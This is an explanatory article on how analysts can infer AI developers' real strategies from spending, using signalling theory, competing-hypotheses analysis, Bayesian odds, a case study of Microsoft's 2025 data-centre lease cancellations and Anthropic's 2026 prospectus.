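# Inferring an AI developer's real strategy from its investments

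## Why spending can say more than statements

Companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish their aims in charters, blog posts, interviews and pledges to governments. The priorities they state there are their declared strategy. They also hire staff, buy other companies, sign supply contracts and rent computing power, and many of these acts leave public traces. A developer's revealed strategy is the set of priorities that best explains how it commits money, people and computing power, or compute (mostly specialised chips). Inferring a developer's strategy from its investments means using the public traces to work out its revealed strategy, then comparing that with its declared strategy. The two may well agree. The method borrows from economics, management research and the study of international relations, where governments have long tried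 to read each other's intentions.

### Who wants to know

Regulators perhaps have the clearest reason to want to know a developer's real strategy. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, argues that because private firms lead the field, their commercial incentives will shape how AI capabilities develop and spread, and therefore the risks of misuse and loss of control. A regulator who knew a developer's incentives could send inspectors to the areas the developer was least likely to check itself. Safety researchers would use the same knowledge to decide whether to rely on a developer's promises or press for outside checks.

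Investors want to know what a company expects to make money from. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) interprets Meta's pricing of its Muse Spark model, near or below cost, as an attempt to turn AI models into a cheap commodity, which a company funded by advertising can afford. Rivals want to know where competition will be hardest. In October 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology contrasted OpenAI's "swallow-the-world strategy" with Anthropic's steady focus on coding. A start-up that accepted that reading might hesitate to sell tools to programmers.

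Foreign governments also try to infer an AI developer's real strategy, and they can act on a wrong answer. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research finding that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

### Strategy as a pattern

To infer a developer's strategy from its investments, an analyst needs a definition of strategy that does not depend on anyone's account of the plan. In *Patterns in Strategy Formation* (1978), the management scholar Henry Mintzberg defined strategy as "a pattern in a stream of decisions". The usual definition, a plan made in advance, left no way to study strategies that came about despite the plan. Mintzberg applied his definition to Volkswagen from 1934 to 1974 and to American policy in Vietnam. *Tracking Strategies* usually follows an organisation for three or four decades.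 OpenAI dates only from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, so an analyst has far fewer years of decisions to study and can more easily see a pattern that isn't there.

Mintzberg calls an organisation's plan its intended strategy and the pattern it actually followed its realised strategy. A realised strategy is deliberate to the extent that it carries out the plan and emergent to the extent that it formed without one. *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent* (Mintzberg and Waters, 1985) places real strategies on a continuum between the two, with types ranging from "planned" to "imposed", where outside circumstances force the pattern on the organisation.

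A gap between what a developer says and how it spends doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lied. For example, a laboratory might set out to do research, release a demonstration, and two years later be using most of its chips to serve customers. Its declared strategy would still be research, but its revealed strategy would be a consumer product.

### When words carry information

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can still be informative, as *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows with the example of a firm, Rayco, that must give Sally either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows her ability. If it is high, she gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the other; if it is low, she gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the other. Sally wants Rayco to know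 her ability, so she tells the truth and Rayco believes her. But if the low-ability payoff from the demanding job were 2, perhaps because the job pays better and nobody can monitor performance, Sally would claim high ability whether or not she had it, and Rayco would learn nothing from her claim.

A developer's claim to be careful looks a lot like the altered game. Careful and careless developers both gain if a regulator believes it.

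Many cases fall in between. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled them in 1982 with a speaker who wants the listener to believe a value slightly above the truth, by an amount *b*. Suppose the truth is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the listener's guess and the guess that side wants. The listener cannot trust an exact figure, because the speaker would always inflate it. But the listener can trust a choice between just "low" and "high" if *b* is under 1/4 and the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2*b*. If *b* is 0.1, for example, the line is at 0.3. A speaker whose true value is 0.2 wants the listener to guess 0.3. Saying "low" leads the listener to guess 0.15 and saying "high" leads to 0.65, so the speaker does better by honestly saying "low". A developer telling a chip supplier about its future needs is in roughly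 this position. It would like the supplier to build somewhat more capacity than it will need, and the supplier can learn more from "a lot more next year" than from a number it cannot check.

Developers also speak to several audiences at once. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, showed that a second audience can make a speaker more or less honest with the first. Boasting about a model's capabilities pleases investors but may alarm regulators, so the developer has some reason not to exaggerate.

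Statements can still be informative, for two reasons. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. Some statements are also expensive if false. A company that misstates its contracts in a securities filing risks lawsuits and penalties, so the filing should be treated as costly evidence, like spending.

### Costly signals, and the proposal to use them in AI

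A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it. The idea goes back to Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), in which an employer cannot observe a worker's productivity before hiring and has to go by visible characteristics such as education. Education separates able workers from others if it costs the able ones less. The signal depends on this difference in cost, so a large expense is not enough. If every developer, whatever its aims, would have bought the same chips at the same price, the purchase doesn't reveal a developer's aims, however large the bill.

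*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts costly signals by whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward. *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 CSET policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies the resulting four types to AI. The last column of the table adds a rough counterpart to each type from a developer's spending.

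| Type | When the sender pays | CSET's examples | Counterpart in a developer's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only on breaking the promise | Public commitments to test and evaluate models | A public pledge to reserve compute for safety work |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever follows | Large investments in testing facilities | Money already spent on a data centre |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever follows | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres | A non-cancellable contract for chips, with payment due even if they stand idle |
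| Reducible costs | At once, with some recovery if the sender follows through | Investments in more interpretable models | Equipment that earns its price back only if the planned product goes ahead |

Real actions usually combine these types of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. But when the United States announces the base, it has not yet spent anything on it, only committed to future payments that it may not make. The same caution applies when a developer announces a data centre, and construction can begin years after the announcement.

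Quek also tested in experiments how believable each type is. For sunk, tied-hands and installment costs, a low-cost signal was no more credible than a free one, and only a high cost increased credibility. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low. The experiments measured what observers believed, not whether the sender was sincere, but they suggest that small gestures will persuade few people.

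CSET's brief defines a costly signal as a statement or action that the sender can't back down from without losing something. This definition fits tied hands well, but not sunk costs, which the brief also lists as costly signals, because a sunk cost is gone whether or not the sender backs down. A sunk cost is informative only because an insincere sender would have been less willing to pay it, so an analyst has to ask who else would have paid.

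The brief examined three cases: military AI and autonomy, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' release of language models. In the third case, it compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a "system card", a document on risks and testing, with GPT-4 in March 2023. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. The brief judged the card a weak signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety because the earlier launch of ChatGPT had overshadowed it, and credited Anthropic with accepting installment costs in the form of lost revenue. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, which makes the criticism notable and made it contentious inside the company.

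The judgement about Claude is weaker than it looks, because nobody outside Anthropic could see how much revenue the delay cost, and the delay did not bind the company afterwards. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as ahead of its rivals on most common tests. Even if the earlier restraint was sincere, it can still be a poor guide to what the company did a year later. Patell and Guest, writing about states, separate two reasons why a signal stops being reliable, and both can also apply to a fast-growing company. In a "power shift", the sender's position improves so much that old constraints and incentives no longer hold it back. In a "type shift", its preferences change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds.

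CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that commercial actors may count costs differently from governments. If investors reward a company for announcing an enormous chip order, the announcement may bring in more money than the order commits the company to spend, so even a developer with no firm plan for the chips has a reason to announce one.

### Signals and indices

A developer buys chips to use them, and most of its spending is likewise not meant as a message. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this kind of evidence an index. *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) distinguishes indices, which observers trust because they are hard to fake, from signals, which an actor sends in order to be read. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* (2000) describes indices as too costly, or too integral to what the actor is, to counterfeit. It equates Jervis's signals with what scholars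 now call cheap talk, and his indices with costly signals. The match is loose, because a costly signal is still meant to be seen, whereas an index, such as a data centre's electricity consumption, can be informative even when the actor would rather nobody looked.

An observer needs a theory to connect an index to an intention. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Keren Yarhi-Milo, 2013) gives the example of unrest inside a rival state. Observers who believe that leaders start foreign wars to distract their publics will see the unrest as a warning, and one the rival is unlikely to have staged, but those who reject that theory will learn nothing from it about the rival's intentions. Similarly, a burst of sales hiring indicates a turn towards commerce only if a research-minded developer would not have needed the same salespeople to fund its research.

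Observers are also selective about the evidence they use. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American and British officials had judged Soviet and Nazi intentions. Political leaders relied on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, and sometimes ignored costly actions. Intelligence agencies, which had spent years learning to count weapons, relied on those counts. An analyst who is good at counting chips should expect to be drawn towards explanations based on chips.

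An index also does not stay hard to fake forever. Once outsiders start watching a number, the developer has a motive to manipulate it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists questions to ask of any signal, including how easily a developer could send it without doing what it is associated with, and how perverse incentives change its meaning over time.

### What a choice reveals about a goal

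Revealed strategy extends an older idea from economics to organisations. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed studying consumers' choices without asking what they were thinking. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B was affordable, the shopper has revealed a preference for A, and a consistent shopper will not later buy B when A is still affordable. Similarly, a developer that could have spent a billion dollars on either of two projects, and chose one, has shown something about its priorities.

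Spending shows what a developer wants only if it could have spent differently. A developer that buys few chips in a year when the manufacturer has sold out has not revealed how many it wanted. The economist Amartya Sen raised a related objection with the example of a dinner guest who declines the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The guest likes apples equally in both cases but declines the last one out of politeness. An observer who sees only the guest's choices, and not the reason for them, will think the choices are inconsistent.

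Suppose a developer signs a contract for 100,000 chips. It may mainly want to build the most capable model, and believe that larger training runs will produce it. It may want revenue from its existing products, and expect demand to double. Or it may care most about making AI safe, and believe that only a company at the frontier can study the dangerous systems or influence the rules. The developer would place the same order in each case. The size of the order does not show how strongly the developer holds its goal either, because a buyer who fears a shortage will order more regardless of what the chips are for.

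Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a stronger version of the point. They describe an agent by a reward function *R*, which is what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). An opposite planner, −*p*, treats every reward as *p* would treat its negative. Combining it with the opposite reward, −*R*, produces exactly the same behaviour because the two reversals cancel. A company that pursues profit competently would therefore leave the same record as one that tries to lose money but always makes a profit by mistake.

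Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy, fails here because the reversed pair is about as simple as the original, and some absurd pairs are simpler than any sensible one. One such pair describes an agent that wants nothing and just happens to behave as it does. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the result depends somewhat on which programming language one uses to measure simplicity, but they argue that it holds for any reasonable one. More observation does not help either, since the proof holds even if the observer knows the behaviour perfectly. The observer has to make assumptions about how the agent thinks.

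Some of those assumptions are easy to defend for companies. Firms prefer more money to less and seldom sign billion-dollar contracts by accident, which rules out the company that profits by mistake. But this doesn't help distinguish between the three chip buyers, who are all competent and differ only in what they want and expect.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it can be to infer a developer's motives from a single decision. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model but declined to release the model to the public, saying that its skill at cyberattack made broad release irresponsible. Selected partners got access to strengthen their defences first. The same day, Pouladian (2026) argued in *The Compute Confession*, an opinion newsletter, that the real constraint was hardware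 and that Anthropic lacked enough of it to run the model at scale. A cautious developer and one short of chips would both have held the model back, and a developer could easily be both. If chips were the constraint, an analyst would expect Anthropic to widen access as it gained computing capacity. If caution was the constraint, wider access should follow better safeguards, even when capacity is plentiful. How much such an observation should change an analyst's view depends on its likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable it is under one explanation than under the other.

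## Setting the question and testing rival explanations

What a developer really wants is hard to investigate because no event would settle the question. An analyst can make more progress with a question that has a date and an answer anyone could check. For example, if a developer says it has no plans to carry advertising in its chatbot, an analyst who doubts this could ask whether it will be selling ads there by December 31, 2027. A "no" would not prove that the developer never wanted to sell them. But several such questions, each about a different commitment, can narrow down the developer's priorities, and the analyst will eventually find out which of their answers were wrong.

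### Capabilities, intentions and warning signs

Military analysts distinguish an opponent's capabilities (what it could do) from its intentions (what it plans to do). Capabilities are easier to judge, because tanks take years to build and satellites can photograph them, whereas a leader can change plans overnight and tell almost nobody. Cautious planners therefore often prepare for whatever the opponent could do. That rule is less helpful with AI developers, because the same chips can serve very different aims. To learn about intentions, an analyst should look for spending that is useful for one purpose and nearly worthless for others, such as software for auctioning advertising space.

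Intelligence agencies keep lists of warning indicators, which are steps an opponent would probably have to take before acting. In late January 2022, for instance, US officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies close to Ukraine. Armies need fuel and tents for both exercises and invasions, but they have much less use for large stocks of blood during an exercise.

A list for the chatbot might include hiring advertising salespeople, signing a contract with an audience-measurement company, and rewriting the privacy policy so that advertisers can target users. The analyst should note how likely the developer would be to take each step even if it had no plans to sell advertising, and how early the step would come. Hiring might start a year before a launch but could mean several things. A new privacy policy would be much clearer evidence, but it might appear only weeks before.

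### Writing the predictions down first

The next step is to list at least three explanations for what the developer is doing. If the only two are "they mean it" and "they are lying", almost any surprise will look like proof of lying. A developer that hires a senior advertising executive, for example, may be preparing to sell advertisements, may want to buy them to promote its own chatbot, or may want to show investors that it could sell advertising if subscriptions disappoint.

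Each explanation predicts different spending. A developer preparing to sell advertisements will soon need engineers to build an auction system. If it only wants to buy advertisements, its marketing budget will grow but it will hire no such engineers. If it is still undecided, it will hire a few people and avoid multi-year contracts. The analyst should write these predictions down, with dates, before collecting more evidence, because later discoveries are easy to fit to a favourite explanation.

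The analyst then collects the evidence, scores it against each explanation and states a probability. A figure such as 70% is better than "likely" because readers interpret "likely" differently and nobody can measure its accuracy afterwards.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method for the scoring step is analysis of competing hypotheses, or ACH. Richards Heuer, a former CIA officer, described it in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wanted to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. ACH has eight steps:

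1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who hold different views.
2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one, including anything that ought to have happened but didn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reconsider the hypotheses and delete evidence that fits all of them equally well.
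5. Try to disprove the hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is the most likely.
6. Check how much the conclusion depends on a few items that could be mistaken or deceptive.
7. Report how likely every hypothesis is, including the ones that did badly.
8. Name future events that would show the conclusion to be wrong.

Heuer called evidence "diagnostic" if it helps tell the hypotheses apart. In his example, a high temperature shows a doctor that the patient is ill but is little help in deciding which illness it is. Similarly, a large chip order is little help in deciding which strategy an AI developer is following.

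Heuer warned in the book's final chapter, *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, that assumptions can drive a conclusion more than the evidence does, especially assumptions about what is in another country's national interest. An analyst who assumes that a developer wants to maximise profit runs the same risk. The assumption may be right, but the analyst should state it and check whether the conclusion holds without it.

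### Does the method improve judgement?

In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer described ACH as a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but researchers had hardly tested it. In a 2008 experiment with 24 participants, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that ACH reduced confirmation bias only among people with no experience of analysis.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, ran a larger test with 50 analysts from a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. A randomly chosen half received half a day's training in ACH and were told to use it, while the other half worked however they liked. Everyone had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew that the Acanda made up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. They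 also had twelve facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew how common each was in each tribe. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives a 46% chance that he was a Conda, 31% for Dengo, 15% for Bango and 8% for Acanda.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose the Conda, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. Guessing would have produced about six in each group. The training did change how people worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with eight of the untrained, and 15 checked how sensitive their conclusion was, compared with one. But only three of the trained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the untrained.

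That omission mattered because the twelve facts alone fit the Acanda about as well as the Conda. Dividing each tribe's final probability by its share of the population measures this fit, and gives 1.6 for the Acanda (8/5) and about 1.5 for the Conda (46/30). The Conda are the better answer only because there are six times as many of them, and ACH has no step for taking this into account. The equivalent mistake with a company would be to assume that a secret change of strategy is as likely as a routine change of supplier because the evidence fits both.

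Twenty of the trained analysts also ranked at least two tribes as equally likely, and nine reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Just five followed Heuer's rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. So the experiment tested ACH as newly trained analysts use it, which may not be how Heuer meant it to work. Because the experiment supplied all four hypotheses, it also could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise have missed. That might be ACH's main benefit for people studying an AI developer, since they have to come up with the possible motives themselves.

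Other studies have also found little support for ACH. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) analysed the probabilities that the same analysts gave and found the ACH group less coherent and marginally less accurate. Rescaling each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, and averaging several analysts, helped far more than the ACH training did. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020), 227 participants received evidence of varying reliability, as in real intelligence work, and ACH again made their judgements no more coherent.

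Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested whether the layout of the matrix affects confirmation bias. People showed less bias when the hypotheses were in rows and the evidence in columns, the reverse of Heuer's arrangement. In a second experiment, most of the 62 military analysts showed no confirmation bias.

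A matrix is still worth drawing because it leaves a record that a critic can check line by line. But the tests give little reason to trust a conclusion reached by counting its entries.

### Weighing evidence with odds

Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning as an alternative. It starts from the odds of an explanation before the new evidence, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

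Suppose the analyst judges from similar companies that there is a 20% chance the developer is planning to sell advertising. The prior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A newspaper then reports that the developer is building an advertising sales team. The analyst thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such a report if the plan exists and a 15% chance if it doesn't, since the newspaper could have mistaken marketing jobs for advertising sales jobs. The likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%.

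If there had been no report, the likelihood ratio would have been 40/85, or about 0.47, and the probability would have fallen to about 11%.

Suppose that five newspapers report the sales team. If each had found out independently, the analyst could multiply the odds by 4 five times, for a combined ratio of 1,024. The odds would then be 256 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. But if all five rely on the same leaked memo, the probability is still 50%. Once the first newspaper has published, the other four are about as likely to repeat the story whether or not the memo is accurate, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1. A newspaper that also spoke to one of the new salespeople would add some evidence. An analyst therefore has to trace every report to its origin before multiplying the ratios.

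The analyst made up the 60% and the 15%, but anyone who disagrees can change them and see how the result changes. If the chance of a mistaken report were 30%, for example, the likelihood ratio would be 2 and the probability 33%. ACH also depends on guesses, and they are harder to see. Dhami and colleagues point out that analysts following the British Ministry of Defence's manual on ACH judge how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, as a Bayesian would. But the analysts then add up the scores, so a hypothesis that makes one item almost impossible can still rank first by fitting several unimportant ones.

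### Microsoft's cancelled leases

Microsoft is OpenAI's biggest backer and also builds its own models. On February 21, 2025, the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had begun cancelling leases on American data centres. According to *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says* (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025), TD Cowen relied on channel checks, which are enquiries among a company's suppliers and landlords. These indicated that Microsoft had dropped "a couple of hundred megawatts" of leased capacity, let preliminary agreements for more than a gigawatt expire, and walked away from several deals of about 100 megawatts each.

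TD Cowen's analysts first thought Microsoft might have more capacity than it needed, but stressed that this was only their interpretation. Three days later they attributed the pullback to OpenAI's move towards other suppliers, including Oracle. One of their reasons, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Microsoft Scraps Multiple Data Center Leases*, was that Microsoft had paused construction at a Wisconsin site that earlier checks had linked to OpenAI. Microsoft declined to comment on the research. It said it might "strategically pace or adjust" its infrastructure in some areas, but that its plan to spend over $80 billion that fiscal year was on track.

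A usable question at that point would have been whether Microsoft would spend more on property and equipment in the year to June 2026 than in the year before. There were at least three explanations for the cancellations:

- Microsoft expected less demand for AI than it had planned for. Its spending should then level off or fall, and rivals with similar customers should hesitate too.
- OpenAI's work was moving to other suppliers. Total demand should hold up, other companies should take the sites, and the cuts should fall mainly on capacity meant for OpenAI.
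- Microsoft was managing its portfolio in the ordinary way. The cuts should be small and scattered, and it should go on signing leases elsewhere.

An analyst who looked only at Microsoft's cancelled leases would have missed most of its pullback. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* compared the 200 megawatts of cancelled leases with an estimated 20 gigawatts of leased power, of which they were 1%. In *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) counted only about 5 gigawatts of binding leases that had yet to start, which would raise the share to 4%. But they also found that Microsoft had abandoned well over 2 gigawatts of non-binding agreements, stopped signing new leases, and frozen 1.5 gigawatts of its own building projects.

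Further evidence came that spring. Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports that TD Cowen found in March that Google had taken over capacity abroad and Meta in the United States. At the end of April, Microsoft told investors that demand was growing faster than the company could bring data centres online, and that it would be short of AI capacity beyond June. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, said the company had always adjusted what it built and leased.

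The matrix below lists this evidence, with some from later in 2025 and 2026. "Against" means the evidence would be surprising if the explanation were true.

| Evidence | Microsoft expected less demand | OpenAI's work was moving | Ordinary portfolio management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft cancels leases for about 200 megawatts | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Microsoft repeats its $80 billion plan | Fits | Fits | Fits |
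| OpenAI turns to Oracle for data centres | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Microsoft stops all new leasing and freezes 1.5 gigawatts of building | Fits | Fits | Against |
| The pause extends to Australia, Japan, India and Latin America | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Google and Meta take over dropped sites | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Microsoft expects to be short of AI capacity | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud companies in late 2025 | Against | Fits | Fits |
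| Microsoft's spending rises 79% in the year to June 2026 | Against | Fits | Fits |

Under Heuer's method, the analyst would delete the first three rows because they fit every explanation. The $80 billion plan is weak evidence against falling demand, because it covered a fiscal year with only four months left, while the abandoned leases would mostly have added capacity in 2027 or later. Microsoft could have kept to the plan while losing confidence in demand in later years.

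Counting the entries marked "against" rules out falling demand and leaves the other two explanations tied at one each. But the count overstates the case against falling demand, because the last four rows all partly reflect one fact, that customers wanted more computing power than anyone had. It also gives no weight to OpenAI's deal with Oracle, which is compatible with all three explanations, though only the second gave any reason to expect it.

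An analyst can break the tie by multiplying the starting probability of each of the three explanations by the chance of the evidence under it, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The figures here are again illustrative. Each explanation starts at one in three, which is low for the move by OpenAI because its plans with Oracle were already public. The chance of a complete stop in leasing is 50% if Microsoft expected less demand, 40% if OpenAI's work was moving, and 10% under ordinary management. The chance of a capacity shortage in April is 20% if Microsoft expected less demand, since it could have been short of capacity then but worried about later years, and 60% under each of the other two explanations. By the end of April 2025, the probabilities would have been 25% for falling demand, 60% for the move by OpenAI and 15% for ordinary management.

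Microsoft's later spending clearly answered the dated question. Its cash spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6 billion in the year to June 2025 to $115.9 billion the following year. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2025), lists $92.7 billion of leases signed but not yet begun, mostly for data centres. A year later, the total was $329.1 billion. Some of the newer leases still depend on contractual conditions, according to BTW Media, so Microsoft may not pay the full amount. If the chance of such a rise in spending was 10% under falling demand and 60% under each of the other two explanations, the three probabilities become 5%, 76% and 19%.

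An analyst who watched only the forecasts could have gone wrong again in July 2026, when Microsoft adjusted its expected capital expenditure for the calendar year to about $175 billion. Microsoft attributed the adjustment to an accounting change that moves many future leases out of the total, and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. Three months later, it spent less than forecast, $45.2 billion in the quarter against more than $50 billion, but revenue at its cloud business Azure grew 48%, according to Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*.

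The later figures show that demand did not fall. They are weaker evidence about what Microsoft's managers expected in early 2025, because the managers could have been pessimistic and then changed their minds. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) argues that something like this happened. It estimates that Microsoft paused over 3.5 gigawatts of capacity that it would otherwise have built by 2028, partly because it underestimated how much computing power other companies would want. By late 2025 Microsoft was renting capacity from smaller cloud companies, at a lower margin than it would have earned on its own buildings. If this is right, the first explanation is partly correct about why Microsoft paused, even though demand did not fall.

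Nadella gave a different account in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "We didn't want to just be a hoster for one company," he said. He also wanted to avoid filling data centres with a single generation of chips, and to build in more countries. This is a portfolio decision, though an unusual one, and it overlaps with the second explanation, since OpenAI's work went elsewhere partly because Microsoft chose not to take all of it. The three explanations are less separate than the columns of the matrix suggest. They also leave out late deliveries of power and equipment, which another TD Cowen note, summarised by TipRanks, blamed for cancellations.

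The explanation that held up best is that OpenAI's work was moving to other suppliers. Nadella and his critics agree on this, but they disagree about whether Microsoft let the work go or lost it. Ontiveros and colleagues point out that the first phase of the Wisconsin site was still not running more than two years after construction began, whereas Oracle broke ground in Texas in May 2024 and was operating there by September 2025. A chief executive would rather say that he turned a customer down than that his company was too slow, so Nadella's account needs support from evidence that is harder to fake than an interview, such as dated contracts or offers that Microsoft declined.

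## Reading the accounts: capital spending, leases and purchase commitments

Dated contracts are harder to fake than an interview, and a developer's accounts are often the best place to find them. Companies listed on an American stock exchange publish accounts every quarter. A private company can keep its accounts private until it wants to sell shares to the public, when it must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The main part of the form is the prospectus, which describes the business to investors.

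Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026, and had amended it three times by November 17. The share sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Why a prospectus is weightier than a blog post

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates an important fact or misleadingly omits one. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them, whereas an investor suing over a misleading blog post would normally have to prove intent or recklessness. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. A 1995 law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but it doesn't cover initial public offerings.

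Companies therefore become very careful about what they say. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, but gave no price or number of shares. It cited Rule 135, which limits what a company may say about a planned offering.

An analyst should still use the latest version available. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the information "is not complete and may be changed", and that the SEC has not vouched for its accuracy. Section 11 applies to the version in force when the registration takes effect, so a company can correct an early draft before then.

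A prospectus is also a sales document. The law punishes false statements and misleading omissions, but a company can choose which true facts to emphasise. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. That is one commentator's reading, but it fits the theory of cheap talk with two audiences, since an investor may see spending on safety as a cost while a regulator may find it reassuring. An analyst who relied only on the prospectus for Anthropic's declared strategy could underestimate how much the company says about safety elsewhere.

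The risk factors are a long list of things that might go wrong. Lawyers include almost every risk they can think of, so finding one on the list means little. Changes between versions are more informative. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that, a week after the first filing, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Somebody at the company had evidently decided that leaving this out was riskier than including it.

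Some risk factors also make the company look good. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". This supports one part of Pouladian's argument about Claude Mythos Preview, that Anthropic was short of chips, but it doesn't show that Anthropic held the model back because of the shortage. A company selling shares also has an incentive to report more demand than it can meet.

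In the section on use of proceeds, SEC rules require a company to give the main purposes and rough amounts, but a company without specific plans can say so, and many write little more than "general corporate purposes". The split between shares sold by the company and shares sold by existing holders can reveal more. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company was selling about 801 million of the 825 million shares and existing holders the other 3%, so nearly all the money would go to the business. Anthropic already held cash and short-term investments worth almost twice what it owed over the next twelve months, so it was evidently raising money for something beyond the next year's bills.

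### From the income statement to the notes

The income statement records revenue and costs for a period, whether or not any cash has moved. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Nearly all of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, after the company's value rose. The operating loss, which excludes this revaluation, was $693 million.

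Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion, or 55% of revenue, compared with 160% in 2025. Most of that went to research and development rather than serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost much more than comparable multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. The short-term purchases were about half of the quarter's $9.9 billion compute bill. Anthropic was willing to pay a premium, and report a loss just before selling shares, rather than wait for cheaper capacity. That is good evidence of urgency, but it doesn't show what the compute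 was for.

Whether a company made a profit also depends on which costs are counted. Before any filing was public, SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's accounts from its products, price tiers and types of customer, and forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. The forecast was wrong when measured against the operating loss. But Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report of an 11% adjusted operating margin, which would be a profit of about $1.9 billion. Adjusted figures leave out costs such as paying staff in shares.

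Simple addition can catch mistakes in press reports. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the first-half cost of computing and infrastructure for research at $9.7 billion, which is more than Anthropic spent on compute for all purposes. The figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries.

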